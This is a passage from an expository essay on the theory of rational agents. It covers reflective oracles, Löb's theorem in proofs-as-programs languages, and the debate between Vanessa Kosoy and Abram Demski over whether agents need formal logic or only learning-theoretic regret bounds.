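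Wyeth and colleagues accept that their result about repeated games makes equilibrium natural only "insofar as it is natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle". Designers could agree on one algorithm that approximates a particular oracle, but Kosoy objects to this coordination. The agents might also stop the algorithm at different times and get different answers.

FairBot has less of this problem. Two FairBots need suitable theories, but PA has only one set of theorems, so any two correct programs that search for a PA proof are looking for the same thing. A reflective oracle also contains arbitrary choices, such as how to treat programs that never stop and which of several equilibria to predict.

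### Logics in which proofs are programs

Some critics object to classical logic itself. In constructive logic, a proof of "A or B" has to show which one holds, and a proof that something exists has to show how to produce it. Such proofs correspond to programs. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Eli Sennesh, who organized a workshop on the subject in Tel Aviv, argued that an agent's logic should have computational meaning of this kind. In Sennesh's proposal, an agent that has not yet computed a digit of π treats the digit as an unfinished program and spreads its probability over the ten possible results. A hypothesis without a proof gets a probability based on all the programs that would count as proofs of it. But these probabilities come from Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, so no program can calculate them.

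In *Strongly-normalising agents*, Bak (2015) goes further by using a programming language in which every program stops. An agent knows a proposition only if it has a proof, so it is not logically omniscient. It can check any proof another agent sends and replace itself with a successor that has the new proof as well as all the old ones. The successor's program must also score at least as high as the current program by the agent's current values.

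These agents never lose a proposition they have accepted, and they never need to assume that whatever a successor proves is true, because they accept proofs one at a time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted an agent that believes φ(x) is provable for every x to believe that φ(x) holds for every x. Bak's argument covers only single propositions whose proofs the agent can obtain. The draft's part on how an agent reflects on its values is also unwritten.

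A language of this kind is still subject to Löb's theorem, as Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benja Fallenstein explain in their 2016 paper, *Löb's Theorem*. If propositions are types of program, □X is the type of source code for programs of type X. A program of type □X → X is an interpreter, which takes such code and returns the result of running it. By Löb's theorem, anyone who has an interpreter for X can construct a program of type X. If X is a false proposition, no such program exists, so neither does an interpreter for X. A consistent language to which the theorem applies therefore cannot contain an interpreter that works for all its own types.

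A simpler argument shows that a language in which every program stops can't contain its own interpreter. Suppose we could write an interpreter in the language, run(c, x), that gives the output of the program with code c on input x. We could then write another program in the language, d, that takes a code c and outputs run(c, c) + 1. Given its own code, d would have to output a number one larger than its own output, which is impossible.

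Gross and colleagues use the same comparison to explain the difference between truth and provability. The sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" corresponds to a program that has to evaluate itself before it can finish, so it never stops. "If this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists" refers to code without running it, so it doesn't have this problem.

The Löbian obstacle therefore does not depend on classical logic. An agent written in such a language cannot have a program in the same language that runs every possible successor. It could run successors for a limited number of steps or use a stronger language, options similar to those of an agent reasoning in PA. There are exceptions, depending on how a language represents its own programs. The language Fω, for example, has a self-interpreter, which Gross and colleagues attribute to the lack of a separate representation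 for types.

### When finite versions behave differently

An infinite model is a minor problem if finite agents behave like it once they have enough resources. For example, two FairBots cooperate, and so do two copies of the finite version, FairBot_k, when k is large enough. Nobody knows whether finite versions of PrudentBot cooperate with each other, so the theorems about PrudentBot are weaker evidence about agents that anyone could run.

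Reflective oracles also have finite versions, which cover a finite list of programs with limited running times. In these versions, the oracle's answers change gradually near the threshold instead of switching from "yes" to "no" at a single point, so the programs' output probabilities depend continuously on the answers. With a sharp threshold, the program T, which does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, would take one action with certainty at an estimate of 0.499 and the other at 0.501. Given continuity, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some set of answers is consistent, and a computer can find answers that are consistent to within any margin we choose. This still takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of questions.

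Even the strangest objects in the 2013 paper may have a finite interpretation. Let Z be the sentence "Pr(Z) is 0". If P(Z) were positive, the assignment would be certain that Z is false, a contradiction, so P(Z) = 0. The assignment is therefore certain that Pr(Z) is greater than 0 but less than 1/10, 1/100, and so on, which is impossible for an ordinary number. One commenter suggests treating Pr as an endless series of improving estimates, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The estimates approach 0 but are all positive, so Z is false at every stage. The commenter admits that the idea is informal and that making it precise would require another non-constructive object.

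In other cases, replacing an infinite ideal with a finite version changes the problem. Kosoy considers AIXI a useful toy model, but limiting its programs, as AIXItl does, still leaves it intractable. Efficient learning methods exist for environments with a small number of states, but they assume that every mistake is reversible, which isn't true of mistakes like jumping off a cliff. Theorems about these methods are therefore of little use for predicting how a limited version of AIXI would behave in the real world.

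The infinite version of a problem is sometimes harder than the finite one. No agent can approve an endless sequence of successors, each using a weaker theory than the last, but if its designers expect at most a million rewrites, they can start it with a theory strong enough for that many.

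## The objection that logical facts cannot be observed or learned

An agent that runs a program may see it stop, but it can never see that the program will run forever. Vanessa Kosoy argues that facts of the second kind don't belong in a theory of agents, because an agent could not learn them and would not act better if it knew them. Abram Demski, who coauthored the theory of bounded inductive rationality, thinks logic can help an agent even where it gets no direct evidence. They debated this online in 2019 and later returned to it.

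### Regret bounds

Kosoy's standard comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a program can do in an environment it does not know in advance. An agent's regret is the reward it could have expected if it had known the environment from the start, minus the reward it actually expects. Suppose a gambler chooses between two slot machines each round, one that pays $1 with probability 60% and one that pays $1 with probability 50%. A gambler who knew which was better would expect $600 from 1,000 rounds. If a gambler who has to learn this by playing expects $580, the regret is $20.

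A regret bound is a theorem that limits an agent's regret in every environment of some class. If the limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret it allows per round shrinks to zero. For example, a bound of 2√n dollars over n rounds allows an average regret of about 6 cents per round over 1,000 rounds, but only 0.2 cents over a million.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that an agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact. We can therefore test whether a kind of fact is learnable by checking whether some algorithm comes to act well whenever such a fact is true. A regret bound shows whether the algorithm does this and how much experience it needs.

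### Kosoy's case against logic

In the 2018 version of her agenda, Kosoy describes intelligence as an agent's ability to pursue goals effectively in an environment it does not fully know. She objects that formal logic adds assumptions that don't follow from this problem. In her view, a hypothesis should ultimately predict what the agent will perceive. If two hypotheses differ about arithmetic but predict the same observations and rewards, no experience can favor either one, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the difference.

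Kosoy makes a similar criticism of decision theory, in which philosophers usually give an agent a model of its situation and then ask what it should do. She argues that a type of model is meaningful only together with an algorithm that can learn models of that type. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent must have learned that the predictor is reliable. An ordinary learning algorithm that faces the problem many times learns to take one box, because that choice earns the million. In the model it learns, the choice is the cause of the money, even though the predictor filled the box earlier.

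Counterfactual mugging is harder to learn. A being called Omega flips a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Kosoy doubts that any agent could learn from observation that Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails. But if the agent can commit to paying or refusing before each flip, it can try both policies over many rounds and compare the results. A policy of paying earns $4,950 per round on average.

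Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers a version where Omega comes back every week but keeps using the same coin flip. Paying is still the better policy judged by the original 50–50 odds, but after tails it costs $100 a week and never earns anything. Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning that treats the two versions differently when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π. An agent that meets her definition pays if Omega keeps choosing new digits, but not if Omega reuses the same one forever.

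Kosoy's argument applies most directly to programs that never stop. One might reply that an agent needs logic for these cases because it could prove theorems about computations it can't finish. Kosoy doubts that this leads to anything tractable that a simpler approach without logic couldn't also achieve. She would study a population of learning agents rather than agents that prove theorems about each other's source code. The learning agents would meet in one-shot games, read each other's code and learn from experience how to reason about it.

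### Prediction and logic as practice

Demski replies that one could raise the same objection to prediction. If only reward matters, an agent could keep a list of strategies, try them, and judge each by the reward it earns, without predicting anything. Prediction is useful because it provides much more feedback. An agent can learn a lot about a situation by watching before it acts there. Accurate prediction is therefore a proxy for what the agent wants, and Demski suggests that good logical reasoning can be a further proxy. An agent can set itself puzzles, check its answers, and become better at reasoning about the world.

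Kosoy points out that an agent needs some experience to learn the rules of chess. Demski agrees, but says that once the agent knows the rules, it can become a strong player by thinking through games it has never played. The time it needs for thinking then matters more than the number of real games.

Demski also sees no reason to restrict the puzzles to programs that are certain to stop. No algorithm can pick out exactly those programs, so any workable restriction would exclude some useful ones. The agent would practice on programs it can run to completion and apply what it learns to harder ones.

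There is now a theorem that supports the first half of this argument. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, study agents that pursue many different goals, such as steering the environment into one state and then another. They prove that an agent with low regret on a diverse enough set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They also give an algorithm that recovers the model from the agent's choices. If an action leads to some state with probability P, the recovered probability is wrong by at most

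√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The depth of the goals, n, is how many smaller goals the agent must achieve in sequence, and δ measures how far the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Agents that look only one step ahead do not need such a model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* extends the theorem to average regret and to environments that the agent only partly observes. It adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. This limit supports Kosoy's position, because although the theorems connect prediction to reward, they don't establish that a capable agent must reason about facts that none of its goals depend on.

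### Where each of them gave ground

Kosoy accepts that prediction matters, because the algorithms she uses to prove regret bounds make predictions. She says that simple models can show how prediction leads to reward, but that she knows of none that show this for logic. She would like to be proved wrong. She later asked for a specific problem where an agent would fail because it ignores logic. Demski had no example and did not want to claim that such an agent is defective. He wants a theory that explains how a good agent reasons, even if a learning algorithm could find the right behavior without one.

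Demski agrees with Kosoy that we should treat a decision problem as one of a sequence, so that an agent can learn from earlier cases. But he thinks the agent should find the relevant comparisons itself, including hypothetical ones, rather than have the designer tell it which sequence it is in.

Demski and Kosoy both say that logical induction changed their minds about Bayesian reasoning, in which every hypothesis describes the whole environment. A trader in a logical inductor's market can profit from a single pattern without betting on anything else. Demski says he learned from this how to think about partial models. It also influenced Kosoy's move toward incomplete hypotheses, though she doesn't think logic was the important part.

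She also asks why an agent should care about losing money to traders if nobody in its environment can make those trades. Demski considers this a weakness, but thinks the trading criterion is valuable because many other attractive properties follow from it. He also grants that logical induction is infeasible and can't be how people judge unproved conjectures, but he still considers it an improvement to know what judging them well would mean.

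Kosoy's theory of incomplete hypotheses is called infra-Bayesianism. In *14* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, she explains that it is meant for cases where we can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An incomplete hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with the other digits left open. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the open digits turn out to be. This matters when an agent's opponent is as complicated as the agent itself, because the agent can't simulate the opponent in every detail but may still learn some regularities.

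### Turing reinforcement learning

During the 2019 debate, Kosoy proposed an alternative to logic that she called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent interacts with its environment as usual, but it can also ask a computer to run any program for a limited time and observe the output. It therefore learns about mathematics the same way it learns about everything else. Its hypotheses can also relate mathematics to the environment, for example that some physical process behaves like a particular program.

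Her main example involves a short, slow program P₁ and a long, fast program P₂ that compute the same function. Suppose P₁ is 100 bits long and takes an hour to run, P₂ is 10,000 bits long and takes a second, and the agent always has one minute to act. Suppose also that the environment behaves as the function predicts.

1. The agent can learn from few observations that the environment follows P₁, because short programs have few competitors. If each observation rules out half of the remaining programs, it needs about 100.
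2. It can't use this knowledge, since P₁ takes too long to run.
3. It could use P₂, but would need about 10,000 observations to learn directly that the environment follows P₂.
4. In its free time, the agent runs both programs on many inputs and learns that they agree.
5. It now knows that the environment follows P₂, after only about 100 observations of the environment itself.

The agent has learned by thinking before acting, as Demski wanted, without proving anything. Kosoy hopes to turn the example into a theorem with separate limits on how many physical and mathematical observations an agent needs.

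Another advantage is that the agent can decide which programs are worth running, which is also a practical problem for current systems. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* that reinforcement learning agents can become superhuman at a task without needing less computation, whereas people need less mental effort as they improve.

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed these systems "metacognitive agents", because the older name suggested environments where every mistake is reversible. One irreversible mistake can stop an agent from ever learning about the physical world, but running most programs does no lasting harm. So an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations, even in a dangerous world. In this respect, the results of programs that finish running are easier to learn than facts about physics.

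Kosoy doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never stop. She argues that a hypothesis about such a program is false if it includes a time by which the program will stop, and that no amount of experience is enough to learn it if it doesn't.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy makes four criticisms of logical induction as a basis for such an agent:

- It sets a standard for beliefs, not for achieving goals.
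- Its guarantees hold only in the limit, without useful rates. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of choosing which programs to run.
- Its designers did not aim for an algorithm that is feasible to run.
- It does not use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

The second criticism is fair, but no computable rate could cover every theorem of PA, for the reason given in the section on logical induction. Kosoy's approach avoids this problem because its goal is weaker.

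In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel extend the idea of combined hypotheses. Each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world, and a mathematical operation on it determines which computations the universe is running. Kosoy later noted that an agent can learn that the universe runs a certain program, but can never become confident that it does not.

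### What learning theory can and cannot do so far

Most of the proved results are about simpler agents. In the 2023 agenda, Kosoy reports a regret bound for incomplete hypotheses in a setting like the slot machines, where choices have no lasting effects. A later note mentions a more general theory. For metacognitive agents, she lists places to start but gives no regret bounds.

One starting point is work on how to learn the structure of automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An algorithm can identify an unknown automaton if it can run the automaton on any input and receive a counterexample whenever it proposes a complete description that is wrong. The number of runs and proposals it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. A metacognitive agent could run the automaton directly, and find counterexamples by making predictions from its current description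 until one fails.

Kosoy has also sketched how a metacognitive agent could use one hypothesis to learn others faster. She conjectures that mathematics always has more structure to find. For any correct hypothesis of a suitable simple kind, there should be a more informative one that an agent can't reach just by memorizing finitely many further results. She considered this very probable but had no proof.

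Learning theory has intractable problems of its own. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, one of which leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, and nothing indicates which is which. Whatever the agent does, it has high regret in at least one of the two possible environments, so no regret bound can cover both. The agent could instead look for the plan that does best on average given its initial beliefs, but when some mistakes are irreversible, finding even an approximately best plan is NP-hard. This is true even if the agent considers only a few simple, deterministic environments.

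Learning can also be hard when no mistake is irreversible. In Kosoy's password game, an agent enters binary digits one at a time, gets a reward for the correct password, and starts again after a wrong one. A random password of 50 digits takes about 5.6 × 10^14 attempts on average, or 18 years at a million attempts per second. The rules are simple and the agent only has to learn 50 bits, but no method is faster than guessing. Kosoy suggests that a fair standard should treat the password as chance, not as something the agent failed to learn.

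She calls a method "weakly feasible" if it runs in time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and "strongly feasible" if it handles a rich set of hypotheses in polynomial time. In 2018, strongly feasible methods with guarantees existed only for narrow problems, such as environments with few states. She hoped that practical learning would overcome the remaining barriers, just as deep learning works in practice even though exact learning of neural networks is NP-complete in general. Defenders of logic can hope for something similar, since AI provers find many of the proofs that people want even though finding short proofs is also NP-complete.

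### Feedback without the answer

In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, Paul Christiano considers training a system to find, for a given x, a y such that f(x, y) = 1. The program f is easy to write down but would take far too long to run. We could reward the system for each correct answer if f were fast, but as it is, nobody can compute the reward.

We could train the system on easy sentences and hope it also does well on hard ones, much as Demski's agent practices on programs it can finish. Christiano is skeptical, because nobody could tell whether the system was still right about the hard sentences. He finds it plausible that a system could learn to multiply this way, but judging mathematical sentences in general draws on many abilities.

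Christiano's alternative uses inconsistency as feedback. One program, P, assigns probabilities to sentences, and another, A, earns a reward when it catches P breaking one of four rules:

- P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- A general statement has the same probability as the statement together with any one of its instances.
- Obviously equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- Every observed fact has probability 1.

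A can use these rules to make P follow long arguments. Suppose P is confident that φ(0) is true and that φ(n) implies φ(n + 1) for every n, but doubts φ(1,000,000). By repeatedly halving the range, A needs only about 20 questions to find an n where P accepts φ(n) but not φ(n + 1).

P always has some inconsistencies, and nothing directs A to the ones that matter for a given question. Christiano considers the scheme useless unless someone solves this problem, and he has no good solution.

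Consistency also cannot settle every sentence. P could assign probability 1 to the claim that PA is inconsistent and probability 0 to each claim that a particular number codes a proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, these probabilities break none of the four rules, and no observation will contradict them. Christiano's game can therefore give an agent feedback about sentences it can't check directly, but it does not settle some of the unbounded claims that Kosoy excludes.

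### Which claims about an opponent can an agent check?

Suppose an agent has the source code of its opponent, X, and can run it. X receives the agent's code and plays C, plays D, or runs forever. The table shows what the agent can find out by running X.

| Claim about X | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| X plays C against the agent within a million steps. | One run confirms it. | One run refutes it. |
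| X eventually plays C against the agent. | A long enough run confirms it. | A run refutes it if X plays D, but not if X runs forever. |
| X never stops against the agent. | No run confirms it. | A long enough run refutes it. |
| X stops against every possible opponent. | No number of runs confirms it. | No run refutes it, because an endless run looks like a slow one. |

The claim "X would still play C if the agent played D" also matters for many decision theories. If the agent's program always plays C, no run can test this claim directly. The agent can change its program to play D and run X again, but X then receives different code. The new run is good evidence if X responds only to what its opponent does, but poor evidence if X compares source code.

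In a game with a deadline, the agent needs only claims of the first kind, with the deadline as the limit. This supports Kosoy's view that unbounded claims are unnecessary. She also describes a game in which both programs keep an answer ready and the game ends at a random moment. A program can start with C, simulate its opponent, and then copy the opponent's latest answer. If the game is likely to last long enough, neither player gains by replacing this program with another, and the players don't have to prove anything about what the programs eventually do.

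But a bounded claim can still take too many steps to check by running X. If X needs 10^15 steps and the agent can run only 10^9, a short proof may be the only way to find out in time. Checking a proof is also a computation that the agent can observe. A short proof can even establish something that no run could confirm, such as that a program consisting of one endless loop never stops.

The agent still needs a reason to trust such proofs, which experience can provide. Whenever PA proves that a program never stops, the agent can run the program for a while. If any stopped, PA would be wrong. If none does, the agent has evidence that proofs in PA are reliable, at least for runs of the lengths it has tried. A metacognitive agent could learn this about a proof checker as it would about any other program. Kosoy is fairly sure that her agents could imitate other kinds of reasoner by running them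 and learning when to trust them, though learning would be slow with a hypothesis that only relies on another program.

Proof has a clearer advantage when an adversary chooses the input. If an agent tests P₁ and P₂ on 1,000 random inputs and they always agree, it can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of inputs. But if an adversary designed P₂ to differ from P₁ on one input in 10^12, the tests would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of finding such an input, and the adversary could then supply it. A proof that the programs are equivalent covers every input. The recent proofs about open-source libraries are strong evidence that logic can establish useful facts that testing can't, and they count against Kosoy's doubt that proofs about such computations are both tractable and useful. But a learned system found those proofs, so they don't settle whether a theory of agents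 should start from logic.

### Goals that no observation can settle

An agent may also care about an unbounded fact for its own sake. In the procrastination paradox, an agent only wants to press a button at some point, no matter when. Every day, it can press the button or wait. If it is always confident that it will press the button later, it never does, but it could not observe on any day that it has failed.

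Demski argues that an agent would eventually press the button if it used a logical inductor to estimate its chances. Over time, the inductor learns that pressing the button today makes success almost certain. If the agent never pressed it, the inductor would always assign at least some fixed positive probability to the button never being pressed. Pressing would then eventually look better than waiting. Kosoy would like to see a rigorous theorem. She is skeptical of goals that involve unbounded quantifiers, and leans toward the view that mathematics should deal only with finite or constructive objects.

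Learning theory usually avoids the paradox by giving later rewards less weight. If each day of delay reduces the value of pressing the button by 1%, the agent should press it today, because pressing it after 1,000 days would be worth less than 0.005% as much. But this weighting is an assumption about what the agent wants and does not follow from any limit on what it can learn.

Demski suggests that human values may not fit this assumption. If our values are whatever we would settle on after endless reflection, they may be limit computable but not computable. Kosoy is more confident in a general theory of rational agents than in any detailed claim about human values, so if the theory excluded such values, she would first try to describe human values within its limits.
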